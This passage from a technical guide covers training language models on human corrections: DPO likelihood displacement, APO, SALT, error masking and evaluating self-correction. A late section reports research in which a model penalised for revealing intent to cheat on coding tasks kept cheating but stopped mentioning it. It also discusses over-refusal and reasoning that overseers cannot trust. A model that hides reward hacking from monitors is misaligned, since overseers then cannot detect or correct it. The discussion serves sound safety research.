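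The score also depends on length. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different answers were positive, so a longer rejected text almost always raises the score. If every inner product were 1, a 20-token correction paired with 900 discarded tokens would score 20 × 900 − 20 × 20 = 17,600. Cutting both texts at 20 tokens would reduce the score to 0, which is another reason to cut them at the same point.

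### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

In the most serious case, displacement caused training to have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request. If exactly one was a refusal, a judging model chose it; otherwise, a reward model picked the better answer. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

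Lowering the probability of one refusal with DPO made refusals in general less likely. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell similarly on test requests.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more. However, a developer who filtered human corrections this way would throw away 95% of the work people had already done.

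### Why small corrections are exposed

A long shared prefix does not cause displacement by itself. Its terms cancel in the DPO loss, so a correction to word 900 is no more prone to displacement than the same correction to word 10. Razin and colleagues note that their analysis also applies to texts with a shared beginning if it starts from the first tokens that differ.

The risk comes from the tokens that differ. A correction usually replaces a number with another number or a date with another date, and the model may represent the two similarly. The CHES score can't detect this risk when only one token differs. Both tokens follow the same text, so S⁺ and S⁻ are the same embedding and the score is always 0, even though the one-word experiments show how badly training on such pairs can go. A developer with one-token corrections should compare the tokens' W lists instead.

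Fine-tuning on the corrections first leaves the chosen text's probability little room to rise. If that probability is already 0.99, its log can increase by only 0.01 nats, and the rest of the gap has to come from lowering the rejected text's probability. But displacement also occurred in models without this fine-tuning.

Corrections can also work against each other. For example, "41" is the correct token after "36 + 5 =" but may be the rejected token in another sum. Razin and colleagues show that such a conflict can lower the probability of the chosen token, and that the effect grows as the two contexts become more similar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an update on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and of others close to it in meaning, but that updates over many pairs interfered with each other.

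### Edits with a long shared ending

The model can also widen the gap by making hundreds of unchanged tokens slightly less likely after the original wording, because a shared ending, unlike a shared prefix, does not cancel. CH-Wang and colleagues saw DPO degenerate on their step-by-step edits, which have this form.

*TD-DPO* (2026) examines pairs of this kind from conversations about autism treatment, used to train a model not to tell users what they wanted to hear. It compares stronger updates on the chosen text, on the rejected text and on both. Updates that concentrated on the chosen text changed the model's predictions for shared tokens the most, and larger changes were associated with worse results and longer or more repetitive answers. This is a correlation from one application, but it suggests that reinforcing a whole corrected answer can make the model worse when nearly all of the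 answer was already fine.

If the developer can't cut or mask the ending, another option is to change the weights of the tokens. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, give shared tokens a weight of 1 and each changed token a weight of

1 + min( 1/p, δ )

where p is the model's current probability for the token and δ is an upper limit. Changed tokens thus count more, especially unlikely ones, but a long ending can still outweigh them. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead reduces the weight of rejected tokens when penalising them seems likely to interfere with the preferred behaviour.

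### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest change to the loss itself is to add supervised fine-tuning on the chosen text:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(y⁺ | x)

With α at 1, the good result in the pen example has a loss of 0.78 and the bad one 4.78, so the two are no longer equivalent.

α is hard to set. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected texts. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show that the upward push on the log-probability of the chosen text has the strength

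β σ( β (r⁻ − r⁺) ) + α

With β at 0.1, the DPO part is 0.05 at the start and shrinks as the gap widens. An α of 1 is at least 20 times as strong, so training becomes mostly ordinary fine-tuning and risks overfitting and drifting away from the reference model. In their two-answer example, α values of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 worked well and 10 was extreme.

For small edits, it makes sense to apply the likelihood term only to the changed tokens, given the drift that *TD-DPO* reports. *SLIME* (2026) combines the likelihood term with a penalty for making any token in the rejected text extremely improbable, because rejected texts are often fluent and partly correct.

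### DPO-Positive and a bounded alternative

DPO-Positive, a method from 2024, adds a penalty only if the chosen text has become less probable than under the reference model:

−log σ( β [ r⁺ − r⁻ − λ max(0, −r⁺) ] )

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 5, the good result in the pen example still has a loss of 0.474. In the bad one, r⁺ is −2, so the penalty is 10, the bracket falls from 5 to −5 and the loss rises to 0.974.

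However, the model can offset the penalty by pushing the rejected text down further. If the log-ratio of "31" falls from −7 to −17, the loss returns to 0.474, with "41" still at 0.014. Cho and colleagues criticise the method for this. In a toy task with four prompts, they found that rejected answers dominated its training much as they do in DPO.

Their own remedy, bounded DPO, limits what the rejected text can contribute. It replaces π(y⁻ | x) in the loss with the mixture

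μ π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − μ) π_ref(y⁻ | x)

where μ is between 0 and 1. With μ at 0.5, the mixture can never fall below half the reference probability, so the rejected text contributes at most 0.69 nats to the gap. The bad result in the pen example then has a loss of 0.76, worse than before training. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen text keeps at least a share 1 − μ of its original probability, as long as every update lowers the loss. They report better results than with DPO, DPO-Positive or an added likelihood term.

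### Anchored preference optimisation

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, start from the observation that a chosen text may be better or worse than what the model already writes. Their method, APO, has one version for each case:

APO-zero = −σ(β r⁺) + σ(β r⁻)

APO-down = σ(β r⁺) − σ( β (r⁺ − r⁻) )

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. The two parts of its loss level off separately, so a huge fall in the rejected text's probability can't make up for a failure to raise the chosen text's. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected text's more. It suits pairs in which even the chosen text is worse than the model's usual output.

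They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints. Each cell gives the result on the June 2024 version of the test, then the August version.

| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | −1.7, +2.8 | +2.9, +4.4 | −5.2, −3.6 |
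| Two answers by the model | +0.6, +2.7 | 0.0, +2.2 | +1.6, +3.1 |
| Two answers by other, mostly weaker models | −0.7, +2.9 | −2.0, +1.3 | +0.6, +3.5 |

APO-zero did best on revisions, where a stronger model wrote the chosen text. On the June test, its best checkpoint gained 7.65 points, the paper's headline result, while DPO's best gained only 0.55. On the August test, APO-zero's best gained 5.95 and DPO's gained 5.05, so the advantage is much less certain than the headline result suggests. The revisions were also substantial. On average, the two texts shared only 43% of their distinct tokens, and turning one into the other took about 1,100 single-character changes.

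These results complicate Razin and colleagues' advice to prefer clearly different pairs. When GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer instead of revising the model's, DPO lowered the June average by 6.9 points. Two separate answers differ in many irrelevant ways, and training can widen the gap between their probabilities through any of those differences. Close pairs give a clearer signal about what to change, but they need a loss that keeps the probability of the chosen text from falling too.

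APO-zero can't entirely prevent this. When training starts, both log-ratios are 0, so APO-zero, like DPO, pushes the two texts' probabilities in opposite directions with equal strength. If the model represents the texts alike, the chosen text's probability can still fall at first. The two methods differ later in training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed that DPO behaved like APO-zero early on and like APO-down afterwards.

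CH-Wang and colleagues tried DPO, DPO-Positive and both versions of APO, and APO-down did best in validation for every kind of edit. This may be because they had already fine-tuned the model on the final rewrites, while most of the chosen texts in their step-by-step pairs still contained flaws that later steps would fix. The researchers also suspect that some intermediate versions were worse than the originals because an edit had left them inconsistent. If a person's finished correction is better than anything the model writes, APO-zero is the natural first choice.

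### SALT: separate losses for changed and unchanged tokens

An older method avoids comparing whole texts. SALT, from Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, aligns a draft with its edited version and marks each token as changed or unchanged. If p is the probability of a token given the text before it, the token's loss is

−log(1 − p) for a token that the editor removed or replaced

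−log p for every other token in either version

and each kind of token can have its own weight. (The printed formula also penalises the words that the editor added, but the paper's description says the opposite, so this is probably a misprint.)

The loss on a removed token can't fall below 0. When "31" has a probability of 0.6, its loss is 0.92, and when the probability is 0.03, the loss is only 0.03. Making "31" even less likely would barely reduce the loss, whereas DPO would keep pushing its probability down. "41" has its own loss, which lowering the probability of "31" can't offset.

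Yao and colleagues trained models on 1,279 edits that doctors and scribes had made to machine-written clinical notes. Only about 6% of the tokens had changed, so the drafts and edited notes were nearly identical. With T5, a small summarisation model, their method, SALT, scored 58.4 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the edited notes, compared with 57.8 for fine-tuning on the edited notes alone. In a separate comparison using GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, SALT scored 39.4, fine-tuning 38.1, and DPO 37.9 or 37.2 depending on β. Yao and colleagues think DPO did poorly because it penalises the entire draft, most of which the editor had kept.

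The lead is small and the models are tiny by current standards, so this comparison can't show which loss is best for a large model. But the idea has lasted. Yao and colleagues suggested restricting DPO's penalty to the tokens the editor rejected, and the token weights in *GAW-PO* serve a similar purpose.

### Diagnosing a training run

Training software usually reports the loss and the share of pairs in which the chosen text has the higher log-ratio. Both can look excellent in the bad result above, so a developer needs other measurements:

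1. Before training, set aside 100 or more corrections from prompts that don't appear in the training data. Put the prefix in the prompt and record the log-probability of each chosen and rejected text.
2. At regular intervals, plot the two averages as separate lines. Plot changed and shared tokens separately too, and look at individual tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.
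3. Have the model continue from the held-out prefixes, several times each. Sort the results into the correction or an equivalent, the original mistake, and new mistakes. The plots can show that probability has gone elsewhere, but only samples show where.
4. Let some of the samples run to the end. Compare their length, the share with repeated lines, the share that stop right after the corrected step and the share that reach the token limit with the same figures for the starting model.

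| Symptom | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Both lines fall, but the samples are right | Continue training, since the displacement is benign |
| Both lines fall and new mistakes appear | Add a likelihood term on the changed tokens, or use DPO-Positive or bounded DPO |
| The chosen line is flat and the rejected line keeps falling | Stop earlier, or use a loss that levels off, such as APO-zero or SALT |
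| Shared tokens drift, or answers become repetitive | Cut or mask the shared ending, then try a larger β |
| Answers stop right after the correction | Remove end tokens from unfinished texts |
| The chosen line rises but the samples get worse | Check the quality of the corrections. If the model already writes better text, drop those pairs or use APO-down |

A larger β may help with repetition because it reduces the gap needed to reach a given loss. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1, for example, makes that gap ten times smaller. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) found that the best value depends on the model. On an instruction-following test, Mistral-7B scored highest with β at 0.01, while Tulu-2-7B did best at 0.02, got worse at 0.01 and degenerated at 0.005.

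The cut points and end tokens should be fixed before the loss is changed, because the model would still train on the faulty texts under a new loss. After that, changing one thing at a time and sampling from the same held-out prefixes makes it possible to tell which change helped.

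## How the trained model behaves

A model trained on corrections can improve by making fewer errors or by recovering from more of the errors it makes. Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two. If a model makes an error with probability e and recovers from it with probability r, it fails with probability

e × (1 − r)

If the model makes an error in 20% of its answers (e = 0.2) and repairs 30% of those errors (r = 0.3), it fails 14% of the time. Halving e lowers this to 7%, and doubling r lowers it to 8%. The accuracy is almost the same, but with r doubled, the model still makes an error in one in five answers and needs extra text to repair it. An agent that acts while it generates text may act on an error before repairing it.

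### Avoiding an error or recovering from it

Replacing an error mainly teaches the model to avoid it, because the error no longer appears in the training text. Keeping the error and appending a correction teaches the model to recover, but also teaches it to make the error if every token counts toward the loss. If the recovery rate r rose from 0.3 to 0.6 while the error rate e rose from 0.2 to 0.35, the model would still fail 14% of the time, and its answers would be longer.

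*ICPRL* (2026) compares the two kinds of data on physics puzzles that a model can attempt several times. Some models trained only on puzzles solved at the first attempt, and others on records that often included 5 to 10 attempts before a success. With equal numbers of training samples, the first-attempt models started strongly but often stopped improving on later attempts, while the other models kept improving. The records with several attempts probably contained more text, and the two sets came from different sources, so the failures alone may not explain the difference.

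Recovery isn't always worth the extra length. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), software agents trained on shortened versions of successful runs did better than agents trained on the raw runs. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.8% instead of 33.6% and took 66 steps per task instead of 74. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 59.2% instead of 56.4%. Raw runs contain many detours that don't help a model learn to recover.

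### Whether to train on the retained error

The usual precaution is to mask the error, so that it stays in the model's context but the model doesn't learn to write it. *Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024) gives the basic argument that the aim is to correct errors when they occur, not to write a wrong answer first and then fix it.

*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called STeP. A small model attempts a task while a larger one checks every action. When the larger model finds a mistake, it writes a reflection and a better action as if it were the small model, and the mistake stays in the record. The researchers added 708 of these records to half of their expert demonstrations and trained Llama-2-7B on the mixture. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is complete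 success.

| Test | Error masked | Error in the loss | No corrected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.555 |
| Household tasks, familiar | 0.716 | 0.816 | 0.702 |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.667 |
| Science experiments, familiar | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.656 |
| Science experiments, unfamiliar | 0.660 | 0.576 | 0.541 |

The corrected records helped on every test when the error was masked. Masking the error improved results on three tests, made no difference on one and worsened them on one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the household game tolerates wrong actions, so a model that has learned some wrong actions can explore more. The 708 corrected records improved the model more than the other half of the expert demonstrations did, although that half was about four times as large.

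The results for software agents are more consistent. *SWE-Lego* (2026) finds failed actions by searching for error messages and masks them. It leaves errors unmasked when the agent is reproducing a bug or running tests, because errors are expected there. On SWE-bench Verified, masking raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 40.2% to 42.2% and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 50.4% to 52.6%. Each gain is only 10 or 11 tasks, but masking also helped both models when they trained without the paper's easy-to-hard ordering of tasks.

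In a more controlled experiment, masking made little difference. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial maths problems, using a program to insert wrong steps into the solutions, each followed by a special token meaning "go back". At an insertion rate of 50%, average accuracy was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it, compared with 91.8% for models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions.

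The models did not simply learn to make mistakes. Even at an insertion rate of 20% and without masking, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Ye and colleagues point out that random errors divide the probability among many wrong options. Suppose a step has two right options and eight wrong ones, and half of the training texts contain an error there. Each right option has a probability of 25% and each wrong one only about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely option picks a right one.

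Real corrections don't have this protection, because their errors are ones the model already tends to make. If half of the training texts have "31" after "36 + 5 =", "31" becomes as likely as "41". Masking is therefore the safer default for errors taken from the model's own output.

Ye and colleagues also found that recovery was hard to add after the original training. They took models trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on texts with corrections. Accuracy did not significantly improve when they used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, but took about as much data as the original training. Models trained on ordinary text have probably read some corrections already, so they may learn recovery more easily. A developer who uses LoRA should still test recovery separately.

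Discarding or penalising whole failed runs is a poor substitute for masking. *Terminal-World* (2026), which trains agents to use a command line, reports that leaving out failed runs lowered scores more than using less data did. Training the model to make failed runs less likely lowered scores further, because those runs contain many correct steps.

*Trajectory2Gym* (2026) also masks failed actions and warns against treating every repeated action as a mistake. Reading a file again makes sense if the file has changed, so a filter that removes all repetition could also remove recoveries.

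Reinforcement learning can unintentionally discourage models from recovering from errors. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) trains agents to analyse satellite data and gives a successful run a reward of 10, minus 0.1 per turn and 0.25 per error. A clean run of 8 turns scores 9.2, while a run of 15 turns with three errors scores 7.75. If every run in the group succeeds, the slower run has a negative advantage, and ordinary training would make the actions that corrected its errors less likely. The method sets the advantage of those actions to zero, and does the same for erroneous actions in successful runs with a positive advantage. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 41.5% to 65.9% during this stage, but the stage also introduced the new reward, which gives partial credit to failed runs.

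### What models do with an inserted error

Inserting an error into a model's reasoning is a direct way to measure recovery. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In a **bypass**, the model ignores the error and still reaches the right answer.
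- In **self-correction**, it points out the error and fixes it.
- In **error propagation**, it follows the error to a wrong answer.

For Gemma-2-9B-IT, the researchers classified 21,238 continuations. They first used rules, such as treating the word "wait" as a sign of self-correction, and then had another language model judge the cases the rules handled badly.

| Continuations | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
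|---|---|---|---|
| All, scored by rules | 38.7% | 18.3% | 43.0% |
| All, corrected by the judge | 45.3% | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| School maths (GSM8K), judge | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), judge | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH), judge | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The judge's figures for self-correction are too high. Two people labelled 500 continuations, and their agreed labels matched the judge's published labels in 76.0% of cases. In most of the disagreements, the judge had labelled a continuation a self-correction and the people labelled it a bypass. The distinction between the two also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Among continuations without error propagation, the share labelled as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions.

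Error propagation is easier to measure. The human labels matched the published ones on whether the error had spread in 96.2% of cases. The published propagation rate for BBH is probably too high because the scoring program marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of BBH continuations, people found propagation in 24%, compared with 44% according to the published labels. BBH still had more propagation than MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (none).

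Task difficulty affected whether an error led to a wrong answer far more than the kind of error did. Changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker on these tests, propagated 62.8% of errors on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained for long reasoning, propagated only 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH. Jia and Mu kept only its longer solutions, so the comparison is less exact.

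None of these models had trained on the corrections described here, so the results are a baseline and don't show the effect of that training. They also suggest that a successful continuation on an easy problem is weak evidence that the correction helped, because the model may have reached the right answer regardless. InT's filter largely avoids this by using only problems on which the model had failed every time.

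### Training avoidance first, then recovery

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains both skills, one after the other. Its method, SFS-DPO, starts with Step-DPO on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong steps. It then adds the wrong step to the context and trains with the ordinary DPO loss on 8,416 new pairs. In each pair, the chosen text points out the error and fixes it, and the rejected text is the step that followed the error.

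In the pen example, the chosen text could be "The previous step is incorrect. 36 + 5 = 41", and the rejected text "There are 31 pens." The wrong addition appears only as context, so this stage does not directly train the model to write it. Another version of SFS-DPO adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error. The recovery variant in *Agentic-DPO* (2026) similarly puts a wrong tool call and its error message in the context, then trains the agent to prefer the right call.

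The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the average changes in accuracy across the seven, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Questions | Step-DPO only | Both stages | Both stages, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Chinese entrance exam | 385 | +3.0 | +3.8 | +4.0 |
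| University science courses | 272 | +1.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 |

On MATH, the largest test, the second stage added only 0.2 points, or 0.5 with explanations. The gains were larger on the university questions, but that test is small, and one model's 8.1-point gain amounts to 22 questions. The models with both stages also trained for longer than those with Step-DPO alone, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

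The order of the two training stages seems to matter. For Qwen2-7B-SFT, training in two stages raised the MATH score from 53.9% to 55.6%. Skipping the first stage gave 53.1%, and mixing the two kinds of data gave 53.3%, both slightly below the starting score. A model that can't reliably tell right steps from wrong ones has little basis for deciding when to correct itself.

### Too much self-correction

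The same paper compares SFS-DPO with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Wrong steps flagged" is the share of wrong steps after which the model signalled an error.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 86.2% | Not given |
| LEMMA | 48.5% | 83.3% | 49.9% |
| S²R | 48.7% | 84.4% | 54.6% |
| SFS-DPO | 51.0% | 86.7% | 33.2% |
| SFS-DPO with explanations | 51.7% | 87.1% | 35.9% |

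After training with LEMMA or S²R, the model flagged more errors but was less accurate than before. One published example shows how a model can lose accuracy by changing right answers. In it, eleven players must each pass a ball to every other player three times, which takes 330 passes. The model trained with LEMMA worked out 330, then wrote that this seemed inconsistent and changed its answer to 165.

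The paper also reports a self-correction rate that is hard to interpret. It defines the rate as accuracy among solutions that contain a correction, but discusses it as if it measured how often the model corrects itself. A proper test would measure both the share of wrong steps that the model fixes and the share of correct steps that it changes.

### Turning back from a harmful answer

Safety training can also use corrections made partway through an answer. A model that has begun a harmful answer often continues it because, as with a wrong calculation, the text so far makes more of the same likely. Replacing the harmful opening with a refusal teaches the model not to start such an answer, while keeping the opening as masked context and training on a refusal after it teaches the model to stop and refuse after it has started.

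Course-correction, a 2024 method, used about 750,000 synthetic preference pairs in which the preferred text turned away from the harmful answer sooner. Backtracking, also from 2024, trained the model to write a special reset token, after which the software discards the text so far and the model starts again. Backtracking reduced Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers from 6.1% to 1.5%. The reset protects the user only if the software hasn't already displayed the harmful opening.

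RECAP, a reinforcement learning method from 2025, starts some of the model's reasoning with a flawed passage and rewards the model for reaching a good answer anyway. The passage leans toward complying when the request is harmful and toward refusing when it is harmless. The researchers reported better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals. Training uses both kinds of passage because a model that only practises correcting harmful reasoning can learn to refuse harmless requests.

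Even a low rate of false alarms can outweigh the benefit. Suppose one answer in 1,000 starts harmfully, and the model stops 90% of those but also 1% of harmless answers. In 100,000 answers, it stops 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Tests should therefore include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and harmless answers that the model has already half written.

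When Razin and colleagues trained models on preference pairs that often contained two refusals, the models refused unsafe requests less often than before. A developer who uses preference pairs should therefore measure how often the model refuses from the start, as well as how often it corrects itself partway through a response.

### Other tasks and edited text

Training on corrections can also weaken skills that the corrections don't cover. STeP tested training on expert demonstrations first and corrected records afterwards, instead of mixing them. The reward on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 0.719 to 0.770, but fell from 0.618 to 0.563 on shopping and from 0.660 to 0.550 on unfamiliar science tasks. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data is an easy precaution, but it doesn't always prevent these losses. Even the mixed data lowered science scores for two other models compared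 with expert demonstrations alone. Phi-4's pivotal-token training similarly improved its mathematics but made it worse at following precise instructions.

Another concern is whether a model can tell that someone has edited its text. A model that recognises a wrong step has not necessarily detected an edit, since it can also object to its own mistakes. Anthropic experiments from 2025 tested this more directly. Researchers put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that, and the model usually said it had not. Those edits were deliberately odd, whereas a good correction fits the surrounding text.

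A model might treat an inserted error differently from one it wrote itself, so tests that use inserted errors may not show how it handles its own. To check, a developer can show the model equal numbers of edited and unedited outputs and ask which are which. If the model does no better than chance, this is less of a concern. If it does better, the developer should give more weight to tests that use the model's own errors.

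### Corrected reasoning as a record for overseers

People who oversee a model may read its reasoning for signs of mistakes or misconduct. That reasoning is an incomplete record even without training on corrections. Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. They also found that the answer to an easy question often doesn't depend on the written steps.

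In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. When the training pressure was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Training on corrections could plausibly have a similar effect if editors remove suspicious statements but leave the behaviour unchanged. This is an inference, since the experiment used penalties from a monitor rather than edited text.

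Fixing a wrong sum is less risky because the new step changes the model's later calculations, but a repaired solution can still reach the right answer without sound reasoning. In one SFS-DPO example, the model had to find the largest possible sum of the squares of four nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. It reached 1/4 through a faulty argument, declared the previous step incorrect and gave 1 instead. That answer is right, but the model wrote nothing to justify the change. Rewarding such solutions for their answers alone would teach the model to write corrections that don't explain anything. MedEvo's repairs had the same weakness when the model chose a diagnosis first and described the evidence afterwards.

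Developers can reduce the risk by correcting the reason for a bad decision instead of the sentence that reveals it. They can also run the inserted-error test before and after training. If bypasses become more common on problems that are equally hard for the model, its answers have come to depend less on the written reasoning, and overseers learn less from reading it. This doesn't prove that the reasoning is misleading, because a more capable model may not need the step.

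### Testing against full-output training

A fair comparison gives each labelling method the same number of hours. At the speeds in the worked budget, 40 hours would produce about 533 corrections if people also read the continuations, or 436 finished outputs with three errors fixed in each. The developer then trains two copies of the same model, one on each dataset, with the same amount of tuning. Both copies and the original model take four tests:

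| Test | What the model receives | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | New problems | Accuracy, length, errors made and errors repaired |
| Faulty prefixes | Partial answers that end in an error | Share of errors repaired |
| Correct prefixes | Partial answers without an error | Share finished correctly, and right steps changed without reason |
| Unrelated tasks | Other subjects, precise instructions and harmless requests that sound dangerous | Loss of accuracy and unnecessary refusals |

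No problem should appear in both training and testing, even with a different prefix. The faulty prefixes should include errors by the original model and by both trained copies, because training may change which errors a model makes. Each prefix should also be tested in a shorter version that stops just before the error. Success on the shorter version shows that the model can avoid the error, and success on the full version shows that it can recover. All continuations need the same token limit, and judges shouldn't know which model wrote each one.

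The tests must be large enough to detect the small differences common in this field. With separate samples of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, but with 5,000 it is about one. Giving both models the same problems usually makes the comparison more precise, because only the problems that exactly one model solves affect the difference. If one model solves 60 problems that the other misses, and misses 40 that the other solves, the difference is about two standard errors. The developer should also train each copy several times.

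The four tests can show why a score changed. If accuracy rises on fresh prompts but the model repairs no more of the faulty prefixes, it has learned to avoid errors but not to fix them. If it repairs more faulty prefixes but also changes more correct steps, it may only have learned to write "wait" more readily. If the copy trained on full outputs does just as well on all four tests, stopping the model partway has saved nothing, even if the corrections were short.
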